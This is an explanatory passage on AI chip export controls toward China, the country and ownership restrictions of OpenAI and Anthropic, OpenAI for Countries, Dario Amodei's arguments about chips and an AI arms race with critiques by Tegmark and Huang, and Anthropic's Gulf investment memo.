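| Computing capacity | Renting it out was not an export | Chips for data centers abroad need a license if large amounts of their capacity go to Chinese or Russian companies |

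Selling chips to China outright became somewhat easier in January 2026, when the administration began reviewing applications for some advanced chips individually instead of presuming they should be refused. The rules in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and require the buyer to screen remote users. Congress may soon reverse this. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to add three bills to the annual defense bill, though Congress had not yet passed the package. One of the three would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and also target remote access.

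### The companies' own country rules

OpenAI's list of supported countries excludes Russia and China. In June 2024 it told developers in unsupported places that it would start blocking their access to its models the next month. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible Chinese business customers could keep using them from data centers outside China. A company's list may therefore restrict its own sales without stopping all sales through partners, and the company can change the list without anyone's approval.

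Anthropic, which already refused to sell in China, went further in September 2025 by refusing to sell to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it does not serve. For example, a Chinese firm could no longer get access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that such firms could be legally required to share data or cooperate with their home country's intelligence services, and might distill its models. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

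The Commerce Department also published an ownership rule that month, with a similar threshold of 50%. The rule was narrower than Anthropic's policy because it applied only to affiliates of blacklisted organizations. Less than two months later, officials suspended it until at least November 2026 as part of trade negotiations with China, so for that period Anthropic's ownership test was stricter than the government's. In 2018, Amodei failed to persuade OpenAI to limit access to AGI to companies and governments that respected democratic norms. Anthropic's policy is cruder than that proposal because it is based on location and ownership instead of conduct, but it avoids the objection that an AI lab is in no position to judge governments.

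### OpenAI for Countries and the 2017 idea

OpenAI now sells AI to governments. In May 2025 it announced OpenAI for Countries, an extension of Stargate, its project to build enormous data centers in the United States. It offered to help governments build data centers at home, provide versions of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and needs, and set up funds for local start-ups. Partner countries would also invest in Stargate. OpenAI wanted to begin with ten projects. It announced the first, a large data center complex in Abu Dhabi, later that month.

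As in 2017, OpenAI needed more computing power than it could easily pay for, and it looked to governments that did not want to be left behind. It presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI" and give countries an alternative to authoritarian versions, so rivalry with China is part of the sales pitch.

But OpenAI described the program as one for countries that preferred to build on democratic AI, and neither Russia nor China is a likely customer. The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy either, so the label is hard to take literally. The Emirates are a US partner, though, and Miller & Chevalier report that Washington gave them more favorable treatment under its export rules in July 2026.

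The product is also much more limited, since governments get data centers and services from existing models, with no right to a future AGI. The difference is smaller if the countries plan offered only priority access, because a country with its own data center may well get faster or more reliable service.

The 2017 plan and the present program differ most clearly in the American government's role. In 2017 Washington would have been one bidder among several. OpenAI said it would coordinate the present program with Washington, and the chips for a foreign data center generally need American approval. Nobody has described the present program as an auction among governments.

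OpenAI promised to keep improving the security of its models, including the physical protection of data centers. A data center needs a model's weights to run it locally, so the weights of any model OpenAI hosts in Abu Dhabi would be within physical reach of a foreign government. Contracts and guards can make theft harder, but they offer limited protection if that government seizes the building.

### Amodei on China and chips

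Amodei still opposes supplying AI to autocracies. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI by building quickly and denying its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he argued that keeping chips from China would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully.

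The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, attacked this strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a race to build it has no winner, and that the United States and China should each impose safety standards out of self-interest. Other critics, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say that restrictions encourage China to develop its own chips. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing the restrictions, and Anthropic has one in supporting them, because they slow down its Chinese competitors.

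Amodei's case depends on whether anyone would use the lead to work on safety. A single cautious developer with a two-year lead could pause for six months without being overtaken. But several American companies are competing for that lead, and Anthropic could not slow down alone without falling behind OpenAI or Google. Amodei's strategy therefore requires rules that bind all of them, as well as chip controls. Tegmark's alternative requires China to restrain its own developers, and Amodei can reasonably doubt that it would.

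Amodei has consistently opposed arming autocracies since the countries plan, but his view of the arms race has changed. In December 2017 he warned that OpenAI's plan would intensify an arms race. He now largely takes the race for granted and wants democracies to win it. China is now a far stronger competitor, which may justify the change.

### The Gulf investment memo

Critics saw hypocrisy in Anthropic seeking investment from the authoritarian governments of the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, because Amodei had repeatedly warned about such governments and AI. The search for investment became public in July 2025, when WIRED published Amodei's memo to his staff. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Emirati investment firm, helped lead another in February 2026.

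In the memo, Amodei had anticipated the criticism. He wrote that the Gulf had well over $100 billion to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He said that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. He distinguished investment from building large data centers in the region, which he still considered dangerous because it would put the hardware in the hands of authoritarian states. Anthropic wanted investors who would have no control over the company.

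He conceded that such investors might gain some influence anyway, because a company that hopes for their money in the next round has a reason not to offend them. He also said it was consistent to argue that nobody should do something and then do it reluctantly once everyone else had. The same is true of many policies, such as higher taxes, which a person can support without volunteering to be the only one who pays them.

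But Brockman could have made the same defense in 2017. Amodei's distinction between investment and data centers is stronger than his argument about what competitors do, because it sets a limit that still holds when competitors go further.
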